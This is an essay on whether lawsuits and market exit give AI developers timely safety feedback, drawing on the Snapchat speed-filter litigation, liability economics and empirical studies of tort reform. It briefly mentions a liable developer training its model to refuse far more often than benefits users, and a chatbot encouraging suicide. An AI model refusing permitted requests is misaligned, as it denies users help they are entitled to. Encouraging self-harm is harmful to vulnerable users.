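# Do Market Exit and Litigation Give Timely Safety Feedback to AI Developers?

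## What counts as safety feedback, and the claim being tested

People in the United States can sue a company whose product injures them. The company may also lose customers and investors, or go out of business. Some people argue that these pressures will keep artificial intelligence (AI) reasonably safe with little need for safety regulation, because a developer that causes harm will pay for it and learn from it, or close. These pressures have long acted on ordinary products, and the reasoning is easiest to follow in a case that doesn't involve AI.

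In September 2015, a 19-year-old driver going about 107 miles per hour hit Wentworth Maynard's car from behind in Clayton County, Georgia, leaving him with permanent brain damage. One of her passengers said she had been trying to reach 100 on Snapchat's "speed filter", which let users record and share their speed. Maynard and his wife sued the driver and the app's maker, now called Snap, in 2016, and Snap removed the filter in 2021, according to *Snapchat settles lawsuit over the app's discontinued speed filter* (Manins, 2026).

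The dates fit badly with the idea that the Maynards' lawsuit led Snap to drop the filter in June 2021, because a Georgia appeals court had ruled against them the year before. The parents of two young men who died in a 2017 crash in Wisconsin had also sued, and a federal appeals court revived their case in May 2021, about six weeks before the news of the removal. NPR's *Snapchat Ends 'Speed Filter' That Critics Say Encouraged Reckless Driving* (2021) followed several weeks in which its reporter had pressed the company to explain why it kept the feature. Snap said it removed the filter because hardly anyone used it. The company had already made the filter less prominent, added a warning and quietly capped the driving speed that users could share at 35 miles per hour. NPR called the reason for the removal unclear, and it still is.

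Snap denies that the filter caused the crash or that the driver was using the app at the time, according to WSB-TV's *Snapchat faces trial over speed filter’s alleged role in Georgia crash* (2026). The parties settled confidentially in October 2026, without an admission of liability, days before a jury was to hear the case. The settlement came eleven years after the crash and more than five years after the filter was removed, so the money cannot have prompted the removal, though the expectation of having to pay might have. While the filter was still available, five people died in Florida in 2016 and three in Wisconsin in 2017, in crashes that NPR connected with it.

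### Feedback, deterrence and compensation

Safety feedback is information or cost that reaches a developer because its product caused harm, and that could lead it to make the product safer. The Maynards' complaint and the legal bills were both feedback to Snap. Deterrence is the extra care a company takes in advance because it expects to pay for harm. If Snap had foreseen the lawsuits in 2013 and never released the speed filter, that would have been deterrence, and it would not have required a crash. Compensation is payment for a victim's loss, which the victim can receive in full without any change to the product.

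One settlement can serve all three purposes, since it pays a victim, costs the defendant money and alarms its competitors. They are worth separating because they fail in different circumstances. Deterrence depends on a company having some idea of what might go wrong. The threat of damages may push the company to look harder for faults, but it needs feedback to guard against those it doesn't suspect. Delay also weakens feedback more than deterrence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a final judgment can come years or even decades after a claim is filed. A judgment that late is poor feedback on a product that has since changed many times. But the paper adds that the threat of a long and expensive lawsuit can itself make companies more careful.

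Lawyers have traditionally thought of injury suits as a way to transfer money. Elizabeth Chamblee Burch and Alexandra Lahav argue that such suits very often transfer information too, and that this also promotes safety, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. *Introspection Through Litigation* (Schwartz, 2015) calls lawsuits "unsolicited audits by deeply dissatisfied customers" and explains how a company can learn about itself from them. In a large organisation, a nurse or a store manager sees the problem, but the people at the top may never hear of it. A complaint can bring them an allegation that no employee passed on. Lawyers then find documents and testimony that internal investigators missed, and both sides organise the evidence into an argument that the people in charge can follow.

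Lawsuits are not very good audits. Schwartz notes that few injured people sue and that the size of an award depends more on the severity of the injury than on the degree of wrongdoing, so a count of lawsuits is a weak measure of how often an organisation errs. The definition of feedback includes "could" because organisations don't always use the information they receive. In Schwartz's research, most hospitals made some effort to learn from the suits against them, but few police departments did.

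Feedback reaches a company through lawsuits, reputation and market exit. A company's reputational penalty is the value it loses, apart from fines and damages, because customers, investors or partners trust it less. Market exit means the closure, sale or bankruptcy of a company or the withdrawal of a product. A company that has closed can no longer improve anything, so any lesson has to pass to the companies that remain. The three channels also affect each other. *Reputation Through Litigation* (Shapira, 2016) argues that the legal system shapes behaviour both through its sanctions and indirectly, by producing information that affects reputations.

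Market exit and litigation give feedback about different harms, though. Wentworth Maynard took no part in the exchange between Snap and the driver who hit him. Economists call a cost like his an externality because it falls on someone outside the transaction and so is missing from the price. Users who enjoyed the filter had no particular reason to leave Snapchat over a stranger's injury, unless the publicity bothered them. The Maynards sued to shift the cost back to the company.

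### How an injury suit runs

A lawsuit begins when the plaintiff, the person who claims an injury, files a complaint. The complaint describes the harm, how the defendant caused it and what the plaintiff wants from the court, according to *Civil Cases*, a guide on the federal judiciary's website. The Maynards sued in a Georgia state court, where the stages are much the same.

The defendant can reply with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff has no legal claim even if every fact in the complaint is true. The judge therefore rules on it before anyone has proved anything. Snap won on such arguments twice. In January 2017, a judge found the company immune under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what their users post (Insurance Journal, 2017). An appeals court rejected that defence in 2018.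 The trial judge then dismissed the claim again, on the grounds that Snap had no duty to control how the driver drove and that a driver's inattention, not a phone app, causes a wreck. A divided appeals court agreed in 2020 that Snap owed the Maynards no duty. The Georgia Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2022 in *Maynard v. Snapchat, Inc.*, in an opinion by Justice Colvin, but after about six years of litigation the courts had settled little more than that the Maynards could pursue their claim.

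The parents in Wisconsin had faced the same obstacle. They sued in May 2019, lost on immunity in February 2020 and won their appeal fifteen months later. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, Judge Wardlaw (2021) reasoned that they were suing Snap as a product designer, not as the publisher of users' posts. Snap could have met its alleged duty of reasonably safe design without altering anything its users wrote or photographed.

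A case that gets past dismissal depends on discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. This includes depositions, where lawyers question witnesses under oath before the trial. Discovery can show a plaintiff what the company knew. Snap's representatives answered more than 1,600 questions from the Maynards' lawyers, and in 2024 the judge ordered the chief executive, Evan Spiegel, to sit for up to five more hours of questioning. Snap had named Spiegel as the only person who approved the filter's removal, according to Manins, in *Snapchat CEO Evan Spiegel must answer questions in Georgia crash lawsuit*. Some evidence is never produced, even in discovery. The driver did not hand over the phone she had with her in the crash, and in October 2025 the judge ordered her to pay the Maynards $109,612 for withholding it, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's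 *Withholding phone costs young Georgian $100K in Snapchat lawsuit* (2025).

Much of the information disclosed during discovery stays between the parties. According to the U.S. Courts guide for reporters, journalists have no right to attend depositions, and the material the two sides exchange does not become part of the trial record. The defendant may therefore learn a lot about its product while its competitors learn almost nothing.

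Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that no important fact is in dispute. If the judge denies the request, the case goes to trial or the parties settle. At trial, the plaintiff must persuade the jury that the claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal case. According to U.S. Courts, the overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial. Settlement terms often stay secret. A higher court can review a judge's ruling on appeal after a trial or, as in Georgia, long before one.

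### What the plaintiff has to prove

Tort law governs suits like these. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a broken contract, for which the injured person can sue for money or a court order. Plaintiffs most often allege negligence, which makes a defendant liable only if it took less than reasonable care. When the claim concerns a product's design, jurors assess the defendant's care by weighing risk against utility. They consider how likely and serious the danger was, what a safer design would have cost, and whether it would have made the product less useful. The plaintiff must also show that the defect was a proximate cause of the injury, which roughly means that the injury was a probable result of the defect rather than a freak one.

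A company's duty in negligence covers only risks that it could reasonably foresee. Colvin illustrates the rule's age with an 1892 Georgia decision about an overlong bolt in a railway brake. The railway did not have to guard against the danger, partly because the bolt had never injured one of its workers that way before. This matters for feedback because the first victim of a new kind of failure may lose in court and still change the company's legal position. The company will find it much harder to call the next such injury unforeseeable.

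Strict liability means liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. It applies to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts are reluctant to add to them. It also applies, less strictly, to defective products. In Georgia, for example, the jury in a design case weighs the product's risk against its utility whether the plaintiff claims strict liability or negligence. The Maynards claimed only negligence. Whether software counts as a "product" was unsettled when van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024.

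A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages for the loss. These cover direct costs such as hospital bills and missed wages, as well as pain and suffering, which juries have little guidance in valuing. Courts can add punitive damages to punish the defendant or deter others. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, explains that punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits how far they may exceed the compensation. A company that makes an ordinary careless mistake therefore pays about as much as the harm its victims can prove, and only to the victims who sue.

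### The claim in five premises

The United States has few ex ante regulations for AI, meaning rules that bind developers before harm occurs, such as required testing, licences or reporting. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that, until that changes, tort law will largely govern the most advanced AI systems. Courts have begun to hear the first suits, including Garcia v. Character Technologies and Raine v. OpenAI.

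There is a serious case for relying on liability. Weil says it does not require the government to know how to make an AI system safe, because it leaves that to the companies, which have most of the expertise. A court can judge new facts that no regulator anticipated, and an industry will find it harder to win over courts in fifty states than one agency. But none of these scholars claims that liability makes regulation unnecessary. Weil wants to change the law of damages and accepts a role for rules alongside liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they could have only one, and Ramakrishnan calls regulation urgent.

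The strong claim holds only if five things are true of the same harm. All five may well be true of one kind of harm and not of another, so we shouldn't expect a single verdict for everything AI might do.

1. Somebody notices the harm and traces it to the company that made the product. This fails when, for example, a thief uses an AI system to steal a bank password and the victim never learns that AI was involved.

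2. The cost falls on that company. It will not if the victims do not sue, if the law shields the company, or if the company is judgment-proof, meaning that the damages exceed its assets and insurance.

3. The cost, or at least the news of the harm, arrives before the product reaches many more people. A product that spreads faster than courts and customers react would defeat this.

4. The company responds with safety work. It might instead hide the evidence, settle quietly or stop looking for problems that a plaintiff could later use against it.

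5. The first serious harms are small enough for the company and the public to survive and learn from. If the first one is a catastrophe, there may be nobody able to pay for it and, at the extreme, nobody left to sue.

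## How the prospect of damages changes a company's precautions

A company that expects to pay for harm can compare the price of a precaution with the damages it would avoid. Suppose a developer is about to release an AI system that has a 5% chance of causing $500 million of harm to outsiders. The expected harm (the chance of the harm multiplied by its size) is $25 million. The developer could spend $10 million on a precaution that cuts the chance to 2% and the expected harm to $10 million. The precaution would prevent $15 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying from society's point of view.

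Whether the developer buys it depends on how much of that $15 million the developer itself expects to pay. The standard economic model starts by assuming that courts make no mistakes and that every victim is paid in full immediately.

### The standard model of care

Most companies choose how much to spend on safety, not just whether to spend. Let x be a company's spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and H the harm an accident would do. The expected cost to society, counting both the care and the harm, is

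x + p(x)H

More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar usually achieves less than the one before. The total is lowest at the efficient level of care, x*, where one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm (−p′(x*)H = 1). A company that spends less than x* is passing up precautions that would prevent more harm than they cost, while one that spends more is paying for precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. The developer in the example has only two options, and the total is $25 million without the precaution and $20 million with it.

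Under strict liability, the company pays H after every accident, however careful it was. Its expected cost is therefore x + p(x)H, the same as society's, and it will choose x* out of self-interest.

A negligence rule also leads the company to spend x*, but for a different reason. Suppose the court sets the standard of reasonable care at x*. A company that meets the standard spends x* and owes nothing after an accident. A company that spends less is liable for the whole harm, so its expected cost is x + p(x)H. The smallest value this sum can take is x* + p(x*)H, which is more than x* alone, so meeting the standard costs less. In the example, the developer would rather spend $10 million than face $25 million in expected damages. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) credits this result to a 1973 article by John Prather Brown.

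Courts need to know much more to apply the negligence rule well. Under strict liability, a court has to establish what harm the company caused. To set the standard at x*, it also has to know what each precaution costs and how well it works. A court can see whether a blasting firm put up a safety barrier, to use one of Shavell's examples, but it may never hear of a new test that would have revealed the danger. If the firm expects the court to overlook the test, the negligence rule gives it no reason to run it. Under strict liability the firm would pay for the accident anyway, so it has a reason to use any precaution that is worth the money. (Uncertainty about the legal standard can also push a company towards too much care.)

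Weil (2024) applies this argument to AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, so the most valuable precautions may not exist yet. A negligence standard would require only well-established practices, whereas a strictly liable developer would save money by finding better ones.

### How much of the activity takes place

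In the simple model, strict liability and negligence lead a company to take the same care, but they differ in how often it engages in the dangerous activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, illustrated the difference with drivers and pedestrians. Under negligence, a driver who takes reasonable care owes nothing to the pedestrians he still occasionally hits, so he ignores the risk that each extra mile creates for other people and will go for a drive on a whim. Under strict liability he pays for the harm he causes, so he drives only when the trip is worth the risk.

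Let y be the level of activity, a(x, y) the driver's benefit after the cost of care, and l(x) the expected harm per unit of activity. Social welfare is a(x, y) − y·l(x), and a strictly liable driver maximises it. A driver under the negligence rule takes due care and maximises a(x, y) alone, so he keeps driving until another mile brings him no benefit. Prices cause the same excess in business. Taxi companies that take due care don't pay for the pedestrians they injure, so fares are too low and people take too many taxis. A court could partly compensate by requiring more care than x*, which would make each ride more expensive.

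The developer in the example faces the same choice about releasing its system. Even with the precaution, the release carries $10 million of expected harm. Suppose the release would earn the developer $14 million before the cost of the precaution. Under negligence, the developer spends $10 million on the precaution, keeps $4 million and goes ahead. Under strict liability, it would also expect to pay $10 million in damages, leaving a $6 million loss, so it holds the system back. If nobody else benefits from the release, holding it back is the better outcome.

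Under strict liability, by contrast, victims may expose themselves to too much risk if they expect compensation. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity, because each side would have to bear the entire loss. In 2018 he argued that controlling injurers usually matters more, since people at risk of serious physical injury already have a strong reason to protect themselves. When the victims are the company's own customers, those who know the risk treat it as part of the price and buy the right amount even under negligence, while those who underestimate it buy too much.

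Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about how far this weakness of negligence extends to AI. In a 2026 manuscript, Weil argues that negligence doesn't cover failures that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because a court couldn't identify a reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be careless. Courts have accepted that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to take. He also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers instead argued that they had taken reasonable precautions.

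Ramakrishnan is persuasive about a release that is plainly too dangerous. But he accepts that judges sometimes dismiss claims that an entire activity was unreasonable, and a jury will find it much harder to conclude that a developer should have released nine products instead of ten.

### When outsiders also benefit

The case for strict liability looks weaker if the release also benefits people who pay nothing for it. Suppose these outside benefits are worth $12 million. The total benefit is then $26 million, which exceeds the $20 million cost of care and expected harm, so the release is worthwhile. A strictly liable developer would still expect to lose $6 million and would not release, whereas a developer under a negligence rule would.

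Ramakrishnan defends a negligence standard mainly because a developer under strict liability pays for all the harm its product does but collects only part of the benefit. He thinks this problem is especially serious for general-purpose AI models, which have a vast range of uses. It can affect single answers as well as whole releases. If a developer is liable whenever someone uses its model's information about medicine doses for self-harm, it may train the model to refuse far more often than is good for users. Making it liable only when the decision to answer was unjustified brings its interest closer to the public's. Ramakrishnan points to vaccines as a warning, since liability probably drove some useful ones off the market.

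Supporters of strict liability would account for the outside benefit separately. Shavell proposes that the company pay for the harm and receive a subsidy equal to that benefit. With a $12 million subsidy, the developer's $6 million loss becomes a $6 million gain, which is also the net benefit to society. Negligence led to the right decision in the example only because the outside benefit was large. If it were $3 million, the release would do more harm than good, but under negligence the developer would still go ahead.

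Weil adds that Congress already spends billions of dollars subsidizing innovation, so excusing developers from paying for harm is an additional, poorly targeted subsidy. He argues that developers can often make a system much safer without giving up much of its benefit, and that in those cases liability mostly leads them to make it safer.

Ramakrishnan objects that the developer receives the subsidy whether or not the model gives a particular useful answer. Suppose a user asks for code that is probably harmless but could be used in an attack. A strictly liable developer could be sued if its model provides the code, and keeps the full subsidy if the model refuses. To fix this, the government would have to reward specific answers in specific circumstances, which would take a great deal of expertise and is unlikely to happen soon.

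This is a good objection to a general subsidy, but it applies mainly to information and abilities that are useful to many people and dangerous in a few hands. A chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide offers no comparable benefit. In such cases Ramakrishnan himself would let a jury infer negligence from the model's behaviour without other proof of it, which in practice comes fairly close to strict liability.

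### Unpaid claims and late payment

So far every victim has collected immediately. Suppose instead that only half of such harms lead to payment, because some victims don't sue or can't trace the cause, and that payment comes six years after the harm. The developer discounts future money at 15% a year, which means that it treats a dollar due in a year as worth about 87 cents today. A dollar due in six years is worth about 43 cents. Under strict liability, the precaution now saves the developer

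$15 million × 0.5 ÷ 1.15⁶ ≈ $3.2 million

The precaution still costs $10 million, so the developer doesn't buy it. Outsiders bear the same $15 million of avoidable expected harm as before.

| What the developer expects | Saving it sees | Buys the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Every harm leads to payment at once | $15.0 million | Yes |
| Half of harms lead to payment, at once | $7.5 million | No |
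| Every harm leads to payment, six years later | $6.5 million | No |
| Half of harms lead to payment, six years later | $3.2 million | No |
| The same, with damages multiplied by 4.6 | $15.0 million | Yes |
| The same, with 15% yearly interest and damages doubled | $15.0 million | Yes |

Either problem alone is enough to keep the developer from buying the precaution. Even if every victim collected damages, the developer would buy it only if payment came within about three years.

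The usual remedy for unpaid claims is a damages multiplier. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) describes the traditional rule, which divides the harm by the probability that the company will have to pay. If it pays half the time, damages should double. Delay requires a further factor of 1.15⁶, or about 2.3, which brings the multiplier to about 4.6. A multiplier of 3.1 would be just enough to persuade the developer to take this precaution, but the full 4.6 is needed to make it weigh every precaution as society would. At 3.1, it would still reject one that cost $12 million and prevented the same harm.

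Prejudgment interest, which a court adds for the time between the injury and the judgment, could replace the part of the multiplier that is due to delay. At 15% a year, the award would grow as fast as the developer discounts it, and damages would need to be only twice the harm. At 5%, they would still have to be about 3.5 times the harm. Interest is also easier than a penalty to justify to a defendant, since the victim has gone without the money for six years.

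The doubling would probably have to come from punitive damages. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), Polinsky and Shavell argue that courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. But American law generally reserves them for malice or recklessness, so a company that was merely careless will rarely pay double.

A multiplier can also be too large. Craswell points out that safer conduct often makes a company less likely to have to pay when something does go wrong, which gives it an extra reason to be careful. If the precaution reduced the share of harms that lead to payment from 50% to 40%, a multiplier of about 4.1 would be enough. Under a negligence standard that courts applied without error, the developer could escape all liability by taking the precaution, so a multiplier of a little under 2 would be enough.

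### Foresight and speed

Damages can deter a company even when courts are slow. A company that foresees a judgment in six years can take it into account when choosing its precautions now, and a legislature that knows about the delay can offset it by adding interest to the damages. Because deterrence depends on companies expecting to be held liable, Weil wants legislatures to settle the liability rules early. Otherwise, a company may foresee a harm but doubt that a court would hold it responsible.

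Neither interest nor a multiplier helps with a danger the company has never thought of, because the damages it expects to pay are zero and remain zero when multiplied by 4.6. The company has to learn of the danger from the harm itself, and the sooner it learns, the more harm it can prevent. If the developer makes one such release a year, each year of ignorance adds $15 million of expected harm that it could have prevented, so finding out after one year instead of six would avoid $75 million. A conspicuous accident may be enough warning, but when the connection between product and injury is obscure, the evidence may not emerge until late in a lawsuit.

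Whether foresight can make up for delay also depends on the company being patient and making decisions as a single person would. A start-up racing for market share may discount the future much more steeply. At a discount rate of 30% a year, the saving from the precaution falls from $3.2 million to about $1.6 million, and it is smaller still if the start-up couldn't pay $500 million.

The race makes precautions more expensive for the company, and damages don't correct for this. Suppose the precaution takes three months, during which the start-up would lose $20 million of profit to a competitor. The precaution now costs the start-up $30 million, so it would skip it even if every victim collected damages immediately. Society doesn't lose most of that $20 million, because the competitor earns it. Weil acknowledges that race dynamics may be a separate problem that liability doesn't fully capture.

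The complaint in Raine v. OpenAI describes this kind of pressure. According to Ramakrishnan, it alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, which cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

An established company may foresee a judgment, but a manager whose bonus depends on this year's launch and who expects to leave within three years has little personal reason to guard against it. Larger awards don't solve this because, as Polinsky and Shavell observe, when a corporation pays punitive damages, the cost often falls on its shareholders and customers rather than on the employees who were at fault. Deterrence then depends on someone inside the company making sure that today's decisions take the future cost into account.

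Ramakrishnan thinks company lawyers can argue for precautions more effectively under negligence, because they can tell executives that following best practice offers some protection in court. Under strict liability, the lawyers could still argue that precautions prevent expensive accidents, but a manager may find a list of accepted practices harder to dismiss than an estimate of a small probability.

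Finally, the developer may know that a risk exists without being able to estimate it. Deterrence depends on the odds the company believes it faces. If the developer thinks the precaution will cut the chance of harm from 5% to only 4.5%, it expects to save $2.5 million and declines to buy, even if the courts are perfect. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that strict liability suits AI because its creators admit that they don't know what it can do. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove what a careful developer should have known. The developer would still have to guess how much safety to buy, though it is usually better able than a court to improve the guess. Weil would also require insurance, so that a more cautious outsider had to price the risk before deployment, but for a new kind of harm the insurer would have no record of past accidents.

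## Measured effects of liability on safety and innovation

It is hard to test whether companies take more care because they expect to pay for harm. Companies that face many lawsuits often make dangerous products, so a simple comparison could make lawsuits appear to cause injuries. Researchers have instead studied places where the law changed who could sue, or for how much, and compared the change in injuries there with the change in places where the law stayed the same. AI liability is too new for such a study, so the best evidence, which is mixed, comes from medicine, small aircraft and medical devices.

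### Doctors with less to fear from lawsuits

Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped noneconomic damages, which compensate patients for pain, suffering and other nonfinancial losses. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that caps like these were associated with more preventable injuries in hospitals. In a draft of the study, they compared the five states with 26 that adopted no cap in those years and estimated an increase of 10% to 15%, according to Nora Freeman Engstrom's review in Jotwell. The increase was gradual. Deaths did not rise noticeably, so Zabinski and Black think the additional mistakes by hospitals and doctors were mostly not fatal.

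Engstrom finds the result surprising because careless doctors pay so little of the cost even without a cap. Few injured patients sue, insurers usually pay those who win, and a doctor's premium rarely depends on her own record. The injury counts come from hospital billing records, which miss some injuries. Zabinski and Black also concede that some other change in those five states may have caused the result.

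The US military offers a more extreme case, because federal law bars active-duty personnel from suing over treatment by military doctors on a base. Their dependents can sue over treatment in the same hospital, and so can anyone the military sends to a civilian one. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared the gap in treatment between active-duty and other patients on bases with the same gap off base. They also found that when base hospitals closed and more of the local patients went to civilian hospitals, the treatment of active-duty patients became roughly 3% to 4% more intensive relative to that of other patients.

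Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital patients by about 5%. Doctors ordered 22% fewer diagnostic tests for military patients who couldn't sue, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). The researchers found no evidence that those patients fared worse, but they did not consider this conclusive. Military doctors are more likely than others to be salaried, which gives them less reason to order tests, and active-duty patients are healthier than average. The same doctors treat dependents who can sue, so their caution may carry over to patients who can't. Safety incidents were also rare, affecting about 1.5% of patients in the sample according to the appendix by Frakes and Gruber, so a 10% increase would have meant only about 15 more per 10,000 patients.

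Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 findings on malpractice reform and concluded that caps on noneconomic damages generally don't make patients worse off. That is a fair description of the average, but it hides some variation. Outside obstetrics, the review's stronger studies of caps yield two improvements, four results with no clear effect and two deteriorations. Both improvements were in accidental deaths in general, not in hospital care. Zabinski and Black account for one of the deteriorations, and the other was a rise in deaths from medical or surgical complications. (The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members are potential defendants, supported the research.)

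The legal standard doctors must meet may affect their care more than the size of malpractice awards does. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, found no sign that care got worse after states capped damages, but some evidence that it improved when states began to hold doctors to a higher standard. Courtemanche and Garuccio note that the improvement appeared only in areas where care had been poor. If AI developers respond similarly, a ruling that spells out what a careful developer does could improve safety most at the companies furthest behind.

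### Pilots who can no longer sue the manufacturer

In 1994, Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found fewer crashes afterwards, although one might expect more if liability had made those aircraft safer. Tabarrok puts the fall in the chance of an accident at about 13.6% in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

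In a 2008 draft, Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and estimated the fall at about 11%. They got almost the same result when they included only models with aircraft that turned 18 after the law had passed. When they ran the analysis as if Congress had acted in 1987, the effect disappeared, as it should if the law caused the fall. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft suggested a fall of about 15%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

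The explanation is that owners and pilots took more care once the law left them to bear the losses from accidents themselves. Economists use the term moral hazard for the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the losses. Owners retired old aircraft sooner, and pilots flew much less at night and became more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The draft found a fall only in minor accidents, but in Tabarrok's account, the published version also found a fall in major accidents that involved no mechanical failure. It is therefore less clear how many lives the change saved.

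The manufacturers had designed these aircraft decades earlier and couldn't make them less safe in 1994, so the study measures users' care well but doesn't measure how liability affects new designs. A company designing an aircraft in 1995 still faced 18 years of possible lawsuits over it. Helland and Tabarrok add that aviation is heavily regulated and its customers have a lot of safety information, so users of other products might not respond as pilots did.

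Some AI users are in the same position as pilots. A lawyer who can't recover damages for a chatbot's invented citations, for example, has more reason to check them. But the result doesn't apply to bystanders like Wentworth Maynard, who wasn't the one using the speed filter and so couldn't have protected himself by using it more carefully.

Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by keeping old aircraft in use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the industry's liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and they blame those expenses for a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft. The fleet aged as a result, and they estimate that this raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. The higher price of factory-made aircraft also increased sales of homebuilt ones, which crash more often. These estimates count against liability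 only to the extent that it caused the fall in sales. Still, something similar could happen in AI if lawsuits drove the more careful developers out of a market and their users turned to older or freely downloadable models with fewer safeguards.

### State reforms and accidental deaths

Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, compared accidental deaths, excluding those on the road, across US states from 1981 to 2000. They estimated that laws limiting lawsuits were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths. This might be because liability raises the price of medicines and safety equipment, or because it drives away doctors, but they could not tell which mechanism was at work.

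Their result is fragile. States that limit lawsuits might already have been getting safer, so in one check the researchers allowed each state its own long-run trend in deaths. The table shows the estimates with and without these trends as percentages, and an asterisk marks results unlikely to arise by chance (the 5% level).

| Reform | Change in deaths, main estimate | Change after allowing for state trends |
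|---|---|---|
| Cap on noneconomic damages | −3.5%* | −2.2% |
| More evidence needed for punitive damages | −2.6%* | +0.9% |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8%* | +0.1% |
| Limits on prejudgment interest | −4.9%* | −1.7% |
| Victim's insurance payments subtracted from damages | +4.7%* | +3.6%* |
| Jury may hear about those insurance payments | +2.4% | −1.2% |

Limits on product liability account for nearly 17,000 fewer deaths in the main estimate, but for none when the model includes the trends. The only estimate that then remains statistically significant shows more deaths where courts subtracted the victim's insurance payments from the damages, a reform that can leave the injurer paying nothing. The same data therefore provide some support for the view that liability deters harm.

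This check doesn't prove that the other reforms did nothing, because a state trend can absorb a real effect that builds up slowly. But another of Rubin and Shepherd's checks, taken literally, implies that limiting prejudgment interest cut accidental deaths by 58%. A rule about interest on awards couldn't plausibly have that large an effect, so the estimate suggests that the method was picking up other differences between the states.

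However, Rubin and Shepherd (2006), in *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths*, estimated that reforms over roughly the same period led to about 7,500 more road deaths. Research on no-fault car insurance, which reduces what careless drivers have to pay, is also inconclusive. Engstrom reports that some researchers found a marked increase in road deaths after New Zealand and Quebec adopted it, while others found no effect in American states.

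Not every limit on lawsuits weakens the incentive to take care. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect the whole award from any defendant, even one that played only a small part. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, found that accidental deaths fell when states changed this rule, and they suggest that potential injurers became more careful. Presumably, a company that had expected a richer co-defendant to pay now expected to have to pay as well. A small firm that builds an app on a large developer's model might respond the same way.

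### Why the studies disagree

The results differ partly because these studies measure different people's care. Helland and Tabarrok measured what users do when they lose the right to sue, while Zabinski and Black measured what hospitals and doctors do when a lawsuit costs them less. The standard model predicts both the fall in accidents that Helland and Tabarrok found and the rise in injuries that Zabinski and Black found. Frakes and Gruber's result is compatible with Zabinski and Black's if fear of lawsuits leads doctors both to order tests of little value and to avoid some mistakes. A study of spending will detect the tests, but a study of deaths will miss most of the mistakes.

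The reforms also differ in how much they changed what defendants expected to pay. A cap on pain-and-suffering damages does not limit other compensation. Courtemanche and Garuccio found that caps usually reduced malpractice claims, but two of the later studies in their review found no effect on insurance premiums. If doctors hardly noticed a cap, an unchanged injury rate is weak evidence against deterrence.

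For AI, though, the biggest gap is that none of the four main safety studies shows how a manufacturer designs a product when it expects to pay for injuries. Rubin and Shepherd come closest because they included limits on product liability, but comparing states is a poor way to measure changes in design. A ladder company sells the same ladder in Ohio and Oregon. If Ohio limits product liability, the company has little reason to redesign the ladder for one state. If it does make a cheaper, more dangerous ladder, injuries will rise in Oregon too. The comparison would show no difference in either case, and Rubin and Shepherd acknowledge that their method misses such effects. A developer that offers one AI model nationwide would pose the same problem, so evidence on design has to come from elsewhere.

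### What liability does to innovation

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared manufacturers with different liability costs. Research spending rose with liability costs when those costs were low or moderate and fell when they were very high. At the average level, liability raised research intensity by about 15%. The link was stronger for research on products than on production processes, as one would expect if companies were worried about lawsuits over defective designs. But industries with expensive lawsuits may do more research for other reasons, and a company can spend more on research without making anything safer.

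Medical implants show how high liability risk can harm innovation. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a sudden rise in the liability risk of companies that supplied polymers to implant makers. Suppliers withdrew, and innovation in implants fell sharply, while polymer patenting did not change significantly. This may be because chemical companies could leave the implant market and keep selling to other customers, whereas implant makers could not do without the polymers.

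The developer of a general-purpose AI model is in a similar position to the polymer supplier. Suppose a start-up uses the model to build a tool that helps doctors read scans, and a patient sues both companies. If medical uses bring in little of the developer's revenue, it may forbid them. That would prevent some injuries, but it could also prevent tools that would have saved more people than they harmed. Galasso and Luo counted inventions, not lives, so their study can't show which effect was larger for implants.

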